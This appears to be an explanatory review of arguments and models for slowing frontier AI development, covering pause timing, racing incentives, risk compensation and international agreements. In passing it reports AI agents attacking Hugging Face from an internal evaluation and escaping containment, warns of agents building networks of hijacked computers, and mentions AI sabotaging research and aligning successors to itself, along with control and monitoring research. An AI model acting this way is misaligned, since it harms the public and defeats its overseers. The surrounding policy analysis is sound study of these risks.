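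Carlsmith wants checks at every new level of capability, as in a responsible scaling policy, rather than one long pause while somebody solves the problem. The checks would use standards that developers have some realistic way of meeting. A regime that could only block development would be simpler, but he thinks governments are less likely to adopt one and that it would probably break down before anyone had learned how to proceed safely.

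Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers must improve the capabilities of their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his view hardened because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

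Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. He hopes this would give developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Developers would use that time for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems), testing and more careful day-to-day operations. As a first step, he wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees', so that they can check whether the company follows the practices it claims to.

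Whether a year or two is enough depends partly on who does the work. Carlsmith expects a plan that relies on human alignment researchers to take much longer than one that relies on AI labour, and he thinks biological enhancement of human intelligence would take more than a decade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some protections are social, such as laws, international agreements and institutions that can adapt to AI. Better AI may help people deliberate, but a legislature still needs time to debate and pass a law.

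### The cost of waiting

Delay also postpones whatever good advanced AI would do. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Carlsmith discusses a 2026 paper in which Nick Bostrom weighs the harm that delay could do to people already alive. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, everyone who dies while waiting for it loses a great deal. Delay then makes sense only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than people die of other causes. The size of the initial risk matters less than how fast it falls, so even a 99% risk would not justify waiting if waiting did not reduce it. Bostrom concludes that this test generally supports a delay of a few years at most.

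Carlsmith makes the same comparison but estimates less harm from delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%, which is about 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Bostrom's figure for individual deaths is higher, at 2.5% a year, because he assumes people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and also gives much more weight to future generations.

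In Gan's scenario, which uses assumed numbers, a one-year pause at the beginning removes about 63% of the cumulative hazard if safety research continues at its usual rate. The benefit depends on the starting risk, so the table applies that reduction to three starting levels.

| Risk at full speed | Risk with a year's pause | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 |
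| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 |

The pause easily passes every version of the test if the risk starts at 10%, the upper end of the 5 to 10% medians Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. If it starts at 1%, the pause is worthwhile by Carlsmith's figure for civilization but not by either figure for individual deaths. This supports his complaint about advocates who want restraint even at a risk of 1% or less, or who would lift it only after a formal proof of safety. Once the remaining risk is low, another year of waiting may do more harm than good.

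The other dangers may also grow during the delay. Carlsmith's example is biological catastrophe, which could become more likely as AI spreads the relevant skills. He notes that this is a reason for any pause to come earlier.

### When a month of delay lowers the risk from AI

Delay can even raise the risk from AI itself, because the existing system stays dangerous while everyone waits. Gan compares the two effects of a short pause:

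hazard saved per month of pause = m × A − w

Pausing development for a month yields an amount of safety knowledge, m. When m is small, it cuts all later hazard by roughly the fraction m, so if A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the pause removes about m × A. But the current system also runs for one more month, which adds its monthly hazard, w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the first month of a pause reduces hazard by about 0.117. Later, less hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and the system that keeps running during the pause is more dangerous, so pausing eventually does more harm than good. When that happens depends on how the developer uses its computing power during the pause.

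| During the pause | Learning speed | Hazard saved by a month at the start | A pause helps until |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research continues as usual | 1 | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Safety research also gets the capability researchers' share | 2.16 | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

Full-speed development takes 18 months in this scenario, so a pause helps for most of that time and does the most good early. The size of the danger doesn't affect these dates, because making every system twice as dangerous doubles both A and w. An optimist and a pessimist about AI risk should therefore agree on whether a pause helps, provided they agree on how productive safety research is and how the danger is spread over time. They may still disagree about whether the benefit is large enough to justify a pause.

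The formula assumes that after the pause, development follows the same path at the same speed as it would have without one.

### Delay without learning

If safety research produces no knowledge, m is zero and the benefit disappears. Each month of waiting then adds w to the total hazard.

Gan proves a similar result for a permanent limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Without learning, the limit always raises the risk, because it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. In his scenario, cutting that share from 50% to 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%.

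A rule that made developers use older models for their AI research would do worse in this case, raising the chance to about 92%, because it slows development most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project, which proposed such a rule, argues that it would postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. Gan's equations leave out this effect.

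The one exception is Gan's scenario, where a pause lowers the risk even though nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer resumes with more of it and crosses the later, more dangerous levels faster. A year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard but later avoids 0.201, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

This result is fragile because it assumes that advancing faster does not make each advance more dangerous. Many people fear that a sudden jump after a pause would do so. Carlsmith lists such an "overhang" among the ways restraint could backfire, since society might not have time to adapt to the stored-up progress.

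### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator has to write its rules before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Gan considers a regulator that wants to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling, and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

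The two promises can conflict. With the scenario's ceiling of 0.0492 a month, the developer needs at least 17.2 months to learn enough to run the final system, even if it uses all its computing power for safety. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the learning takes at least 34.4 months and the developer misses the deadline. The promises become impossible to keep together when productivity falls below

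17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

of the assumed value. Rearranging the work cannot help, because the developer needs the knowledge in any case and cannot gain it any faster.

Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, and the second year would matter. With a delay of 24 months instead of 12, the developer has 42 months, and the threshold falls to about 0.41.

If the regulator cannot rule out such low productivity, it has to decide whether a predictable level of safety matters more than predictable dates. A ceiling on hazard maintains the level of safety but allows delays. Gan's version of this rule delays development by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. A rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power keeps the dates but lets the risk turn out higher or lower. Companies and customers might prefer the predictable dates, but they would be accepting an unknown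 level of risk.

### Learn first, then replay

Above the threshold of 0.57, both promises might be possible, but the developer still needs a plan that does the learning and also builds the systems. Gan proposes one that he calls learn-then-replay:

1. For 12 months the developer stops improving its models and uses all its computing power for safety research.
2. It then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed, reaching every milestone exactly 12 months late.
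3. Throughout this replay, it uses all the computing power that development doesn't need for more safety research.

The plan works because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so it quadruples during the year of learning. Capability research would have taken half of the developer's computing power at the original date. A year later, the same research would take an eighth, which leaves seven eighths for safety. If computing power doubled only once a year, the research would take a quarter, and if computing power didn't grow at all, the research would still take half.

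Gan calculates that both promises hold under the plan as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. At that level, the year of learning produces 1.96 of safety knowledge and the replay another 2.78, for a total of 4.74, which is just enough to bring the last step under the ceiling. This is more than the earlier requirement of 4.05, which covered only running the final system, because advancing to it at full speed doubles the hazard. If the multiple is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

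The next table compares this plan with two versions that lose less service value because they leave some computing power for customers. Service value is Gan's measure of what customers get from AI, and the losses are relative to full speed.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost | Two-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
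| Full speed | About 3.1 | 75% at productivity 1 | None | None |
| A year of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% at productivity 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% | All |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 1 | 8% at productivity 1 | 4.1% | About half |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% at productivity 1 | 4.7% | 51% |

Giving up 13% of five years' services to cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% seems worthwhile. The comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75% is for normal productivity, and full speed would be more dangerous at 0.69. Gan also doesn't reduce the value of future services for the chance that a catastrophe prevents them, and at a 75% risk, most of what the full-speed customers are supposed to gain may never arrive.

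However, the 13% is an average over five years in which AI services grow enormously. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years, so losing all the early services barely reduces the total. Under the safest plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months, so a private company would earn no revenue from them, but Gan assumes that its computing power keeps doubling anyway. Without that growth, the loss from the replay would no longer be small. A government could fund the developer, or the developer could choose the 7.5-month version, but that version leaves no room for error if safety research is less productive than hoped.

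A regulator would also have to check that the computing power goes to safety research, which Gan admits is hard to tell apart from capability research.

### Does safety research need a stronger frontier?

Learn-then-replay relies on a year of research on the weakest system in the scenario to protect much stronger ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the objection that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones and because strong systems can do some of the research themselves. Slowing AI development would then slow safety research too. They still reject the conclusion that countries should race.

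Amodei seems to think that this was once a good objection. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he considers the 2023 call for a pause premature. Amodei writes that studying the alignment risks of models at that time felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

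Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing shortens the time each generation of AI can contribute to safety research. If development goes twice as fast, developers can use each generation for only half as long before replacing it. They therefore make less safety progress before AI reaches any given level of capability.

This reply works even if stronger AI makes safety research far more productive. Suppose researchers make 1 unit of safety progress a year with today's systems and 5 units a year with the next generation. A developer that spends a year with each makes 6 units before moving to the third generation, while one that spends six months with each makes 3. The faster developer gets better research tools sooner, but it also reaches the more dangerous systems sooner and with less preparation.

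The objection is stronger against a complete pause. In the same example, a developer that stops at today's systems needs five years to make the progress it could make in one year with the next generation.

Gan uses his model to compare starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the capability researchers' computing power goes to safety. With his usual assumptions, pausing at the beginning is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario. Waiting is clearly better only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful as capability rises. The best start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

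A pause can therefore be useful even if it isn't perfectly timed. But if half of the early knowledge were lost, learn-then-replay would deliver both of its promised results only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes.

Some evidence on how much safety research has depended on frontier models comes from an analyst who collected 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. The analyst had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the central result of each depended on frontier capability. The model scored 477 and found too little evidence to score the rest. The analyst also looked separately at 96 scored papers in the top quarter by citations per year.

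| Role of frontier models | All 477 | The 96 highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, because the work used weaker models or none | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones could establish the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Necessary for the central result | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Influential work gained more from strong models but rarely required them. About 87% of interpretability papers needed no frontier model, while most work on evaluations benefited from stronger models. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems needed frontier models most often, in 8.9% of cases, presumably because a weak model is a poor test of whether a control method can stop a strong one.

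The scores are rough. The analyst had labelled only ten papers by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores matched five of those labels and were one level off on the other five, usually because it rated the work as more dependent on strong models. The finding that few papers get the top score is more reliable, since only 5% of a 100-paper sample did even with instructions that favoured high scores. The collection also excludes unpublished work inside the leading companies, which probably depends most on frontier models.

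A bigger problem is that these figures measure each paper against the frontier at the time. A model well behind the frontier in 2025 might have been the best in the world in 2022. Before 2023, 88% of the work needed no frontier model, but in 2023 the share dropped to 61%, possibly because capable chat models had given researchers something new to study. Past advances apparently did lead to new safety research. The figures suggest that researchers would have plenty to do during a pause, but they cannot show whether the next advance would make more important work possible.

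*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* argues that safety research on today's models could keep its value, although it is mostly less valuable than later research will be. The strongest models that developers can confidently trust not to scheme may be about as capable as today's. Developers would need such models to monitor more powerful ones and to run experiments in which researchers plant misbehaviour in a model to test whether they can detect it. Those experiments must start with a model that isn't already misaligned.

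The second reason is computing power. Once AI systems do most of the research labour, experiments may use most of the computing power, which would make smaller experiments more attractive. For example, suppose an experiment requires running a large model a million times, while the AI researcher needs only 1,000 runs of its own to set it up. If the researcher could use 10,000 more runs to design an equally useful experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power, the total would fall from about 1,000,000 runs to the equivalent of about 21,000. Much future safety research might then use models no stronger than current ones. Both reasons are forecasts, however, and the post predicts that the best trusted models will be much more capable than today's.

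Developers could also pause to find out whether further alignment progress requires more advanced AI. A reply to *an ai slowdown is better than a pause* observes that very little effort has gone into theoretical alignment work, which needs no new models. If the pause shows that more advanced AI is needed, developers can end it and increase capabilities slowly. This seems sensible as long as they do go slowly afterwards, when they may have a year's worth of extra computing power available.

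### What developers did in 2026

Developers' pauses in 2026 left time for far less than a year of safety research. Anthropic's revised scaling policy dropped the first version's pledge to pause, but Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training during the year. The longest complete stop described so far, at OpenAI in September, lasted 11 days.

At the rate in Gan's scenario, 11 days of ordinary safety research would remove about 3% of later hazard. That figure is a poor measure of what OpenAI gained, because the company needed the time to deal with a specific containment failure. Such pauses show that a leading company can stop when it has an urgent reason, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for a year when nothing has visibly gone wrong, which is when a pause is most useful in Gan's model.

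OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and was still withholding it in November. This keeps the model from the public and limits what it can do, but it still counts towards OpenAI's capability frontier because it already exists. If OpenAI runs it internally, some of its state hazard remains. Shelving a finished model therefore reduces risk less than delaying its training would have.

The argument has since turned to law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, so they can reduce it through careful training, testing and a willingness to hold models back. In a December reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says this assumes that good operations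 and moderate caution are enough. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself.

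## Several developers under one shared danger

The objection that a company encourages its rivals to race by racing itself is about incentives. Each developer keeps most of the profit from its own speed, but a catastrophe would hurt them all, so each has a reason to go faster than they would if they decided together. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of this problem, in which the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. The developers in this model choose only once, so none can respond to a rival. Later models let developers observe and respond to each other, which makes restraint possible in some cases. The papers from 2026 are preprints, and their numbers come from assumed scenarios.

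### When rivals hold back by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed whenever they like. Each firm's profit depends on its own capability, A₁, and its rival's, A₂:

profit = e^(α × A₁ − β × A₂)

Four quantities determine how the firms behave:

- α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit.
- β is how strongly the rival's capability lowers it. It is smaller than α, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.
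- g is the speed at which the safety threshold rises, where 1 is a firm's full speed.
- λ is the effective hazard. If the danger grows during a race, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold equally valuable to a firm.

An outcome is stable if neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour. For two firms that start level at the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives three cases:

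- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The lower cutoff is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, so λ equals that hazard. The table shows the value of each firm's future profits as a multiple of its current profit, using the discount rate of 3 per period from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

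| Hazard per period | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a world where both firms race with one where both pace. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per period, so each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this extra growth, both firms prefer to race and would turn down a binding agreement to pace. A hazard of 0.4 means a 33% chance of disaster in every period, but it is low by this standard because the firms count only their own lost profits, not the losses to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms cared about those other losses.

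The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm slows down, it loses the whole benefit of its own extra capability, (1 − g)α, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. Between the cutoffs, each firm therefore wants to pace if the other will and race otherwise. Firms that would both be better off pacing can still end up racing because neither expects the other to hold back.

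A leader can't necessarily fix this by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead paces while its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both firms become permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its future profits are then worth 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing, so racing is the better choice.

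Two firms can sustain pacing through a threat that if either breaks the arrangement, both will race forever afterwards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people respond to each other in this way. Its participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices. They were also more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They were playing an idealised game, so the experiment is weak evidence about what companies would do with billions of dollars at stake.

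The theorem proves less about the first case than its short version suggests. It rules out permanent pacing, but proving that the firms must race without a break requires assuming that they discount the future heavily. In the table's first row, the discount rate would have to be above 4.6 per period instead of 3.

Pacing also has to start early. If the firms in the middle row are already above the threshold, they must first go through a dangerous pause in which they also lose growth. Once they are more than about 0.05 units above it, both would rather race. Rivals that might have stayed within the safety range on their own may therefore not want to return to it.

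### Faster safety and hidden models

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because a firm that paces gives up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms facing a hazard of 0.4 would then pace instead of race.

This doesn't always remove racing. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes the race less dangerous, because the firms pull ahead of the threshold more slowly. With the example's other values, racing remains stable at g = 0.5 as long as each unit of distance adds less than about 7.5 to the hazard. That limit falls only to 4 as g approaches 1, so if each unit adds less than 4, racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

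The threat to race works only if firms notice that a rival has broken the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that build a model internally and deploy it L periods later, when the rival first sees it. A firm that secretly races during this time gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before anyone can respond. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, pacing survives only if the delay is at most about 0.35 periods, or about four months if a period is a year. Below the lower cutoff no delay is short enough, and above the upper cutoff pacing survives any delay.

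Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company to track its internal research could shorten the delay. The evaluators Amodei proposed would check safety practices. To help with pacing, they would also have to tell rivals how capable the company's unreleased models are, and companies may be much less willing to accept that than safety checks.

This part of the model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. This is too optimistic, because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation. Hidden systems can add to the danger directly as well as make cooperation harder.

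### Three developers and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds competition to his 18-month scenario to estimate how much a common rule would achieve. Three developers each put 5% of their computing power into safety and choose a fixed share for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. One developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total stake, and a developer improves its chances of winning by reaching the top of the capability scale early. A developer that gets there a year before its two rivals, who arrive together, wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

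Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a developer accepts it. If the three developers decide together, they need a reduction of 0.0025 to compensate for getting their profits later. A developer deciding alone needs about 0.083, or 33 times as much. It bears only a third of the loss that its speed can cause, which triples the requirement to 0.0075. It needs the other 0.075 or so because each month of delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize.

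| Arrangement | Share for capability research | Months to the top of the scale | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% for safety | 75% | 16 | 53.6% |
| One slows down, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 20 for the others | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
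| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The common rule almost stops capability research at first. Development still finishes after 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout. By then it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than a developer's total at the start. If computing power grew more slowly, development under the same rule would take much longer.

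Requiring every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety lowers the risk, but only to 53.6%. The developers still compete, and they use all their remaining computing power for capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

Restraint by one developer alone achieves about 27% of what the common rule does. Its two rivals slow down somewhat but continue to race each other, and a catastrophe at either of them destroys all three. With a smaller prize, the rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up slightly. A promise by all three to adopt the common share wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each could gain by speeding up again.

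### How much depends on the 75 percent

The 75% in the first row is an input Gan borrowed, and he chose the importance of arriving early so that the developers would put 50% of their computing power into research. His model therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be to explain a race this fast, and what a common rule would then change. It doesn't show that real companies will race this fast.

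Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule now reduces the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original case. Removing the competition for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 91%. These percentages depend on removing the prize first. If Gan first makes each developer count the full danger it causes, removing the prize closes 20% of the gap in the lower-risk case and 39% in the original one. Averaged over both orders, removing the prize closes 44% of the gap in the lower-risk case and 65% in the original.

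If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no level of competition in Gan's model makes all three developers settle on a 50% share. AI researchers' median survey estimates are lower, at 5 to 10%, although Gan's figure is for a rapid takeoff and should arguably be higher than a general estimate. The model is therefore of little use to someone who accepts the survey figures. It also does not produce the assumed race if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months.

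The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. The common rule is safer than the race at both levels of risk and in the slower, 36-month version of the scenario.

### More competitors, or fewer secrets

In Gan's main scenario, two racing developers take 27.7 months and face a 53% risk, while four or five take 14.6 months and face an 81% risk. Gan assumes that the total danger at any given common speed is the same however many developers there are, so the increase in risk comes entirely from the developers' choices. If each additional frontier also adds its own danger, each developer may choose to go slower, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

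*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share towards speed, which makes the race riskier, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

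Developers can also weaken the competition without merging, by sharing their research. In Gan's model, they slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately. They then work from one shared frontier, so no one can get ahead and win the prize by going faster. Each developer's research also advances everyone, so it has to weigh the whole danger its work adds against the benefit of arriving sooner.

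Gan describes this as an ideal case. A developer that delays publishing a discovery keeps a head start until it publishes. Developers could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish. The result applies to sharing research findings, so disclosing a company's safety spending to outsiders through an audit would not have the same effect.

Persuading companies to adopt full publication would also be hard, since its benefit comes from preventing any of them from winning. A company that thinks it is ahead would give up the most.

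### Does a wider safety range tempt developers to go faster?

The usual argument for safety research assumes that developers don't respond to the research by building something more dangerous. Economists call this response risk compensation. A common example is a driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes.

This can happen even when a developer has no rival. Suppose a developer chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer values survival at C + 1, where the 1 is the value of life without advanced AI, and catastrophe at zero. Its best choice is C = S − 1, as long as that isn't negative. The table assumes the developer has no use for more than 3 units of capability.

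| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

More safety work makes any given system safer, but at first it raises the total risk, because a developer that would have built nothing now builds something. Once the developer has all the capability it wants, further safety work lowers the risk. Without that limit, the risk would keep rising towards 63%. The numbers are invented, and the important question is how much more capability a developer would want if it were safer. Frontier AI companies seem to be far from having all the capability they want.

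Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find a similar effect between states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they model two competitors that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. Risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making the riskiest versions safer when the competitors aren't already deploying them. If a state already deploys the riskiest version, it has nothing riskier to move to.

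In the same model, the shared risk depends partly on how far one developer trails the other. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the trailing developer is not very capable, the trailing developer doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing developer is close behind, it may gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up, so a wider lead isn't always safer.

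*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about software based on related work, describes a hypothetical AI breakthrough that lets developers align many systems with little loss of performance. Several years later, the systems companies deploy could still be as risky as before, even though every company knows about the method.

In Gan's model, developers offset only part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If it became 25% more productive and they didn't change their behaviour, the full-speed risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tests, racing faster cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety research is still clearly worth doing under these assumptions.

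The response can be much stronger in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms may switch from pacing to racing. Suppose safety researchers reduce the hazard above the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 in the earlier example. The firms could have paced at the threshold without risk when the hazard was 0.8, but permanent pacing is no longer stable at 0.4, and firms that race face a 33% chance of disaster every period. A faster-moving threshold instead encourages pacing, because firms give up less by staying at it. Whether safety progress encourages restraint therefore depends partly on whether it moves the threshold or reduces the hazard above it.

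*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes a more pessimistic argument. It compares safety measures to chalk that helps a climber hold on. If she is going to fall eventually, the chalk only makes her fall from higher up. Similarly, a safety measure could delay an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough for the failure to be much worse. This follows if failure is inevitable and more safety only postpones it. In Carlsmith's model, however, safety progress is meant to let developers reach higher levels of capability without failing at all. People may also learn from the extra time, as they do in Gan's scenario. The argument is most worrying for methods that hide small failures, because developers then lose warnings at lower capability.

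### Rivals abroad and growing computing power

A national rule can stop companies in one country from racing each other, but it doesn't bind a rival country. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down and takes about 12 months to catch up.

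This gives the leader some room to slow down, but not enough for the common rule from the three-developer model. At a research share of 0.06%, the follower would overtake after about 13.6 months. Other national rules can raise the global risk. If the leader caps its hazard while the follower races, the leader's own risk, ignoring the follower, falls from 75% to 65%, but the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. The cap delays the leader most at high capability, and the follower's less careful programme reaches similar levels during the delay.

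An agreement to pause together avoids this, but either country might secretly continue. The other would then have to find out and restart its own programme before it fell behind. Gan's main finding is that the time available to do this shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries keep the agreement and the capability gap stays the same. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster.

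| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspections can deter cheating even if they might miss a violation. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, an undiscovered breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If inspectors have a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time, its expected value is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5, so the country gains nothing by cheating. A government might still find this protection inadequate, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

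As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain the same chance, which costs more. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the original agreement lasts until month 25.5.

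These dates are fragile because they depend on invented values for survival and strategic control, for which Gan says there is no evidence. When he uses the catastrophe risks from his own scenario, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. More equal rivals also have less time: a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and the agreement then doesn't work at all at the original monitoring cost.

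Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, longer than any of these periods. The plan includes inspections of chips and data centres, and Gan's result suggests that the two countries should use these inspections to limit the growth of computing power as well as what each side does with it. The time available to respond wouldn't shrink if computing power stopped growing, but if it doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in the main example would last only until month 10.9.

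### The letter and the accord

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it asked the US government to support work with other countries on the tools that a coordinated slowdown would require. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a request to build the brakes. Gan's model supports this request fairly well, since cheaper monitoring extends an international agreement more than any other change he tests on the main example. The statement is also some evidence that many employees would prefer a joint slowdown to the current race, though they don't set their companies' strategy.

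The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The President signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company promises four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

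Gan concludes that it will not slow the race in his model, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up. The audits could reduce risk by making companies do more safety work, but his 53.6% figure suggests that the benefit might be limited, since it already assumes that every developer spends five times its usual share on safety. Even if the four layers became law, each company would still be free to choose its speed.

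This is probably a little too harsh on the accord. Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits and oversight work, and an auditor that stops a dangerous training run would slow a company down even without a formal limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could also help if they showed rivals what each company had built internally. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may still not know.

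### The case against coordinated slowing

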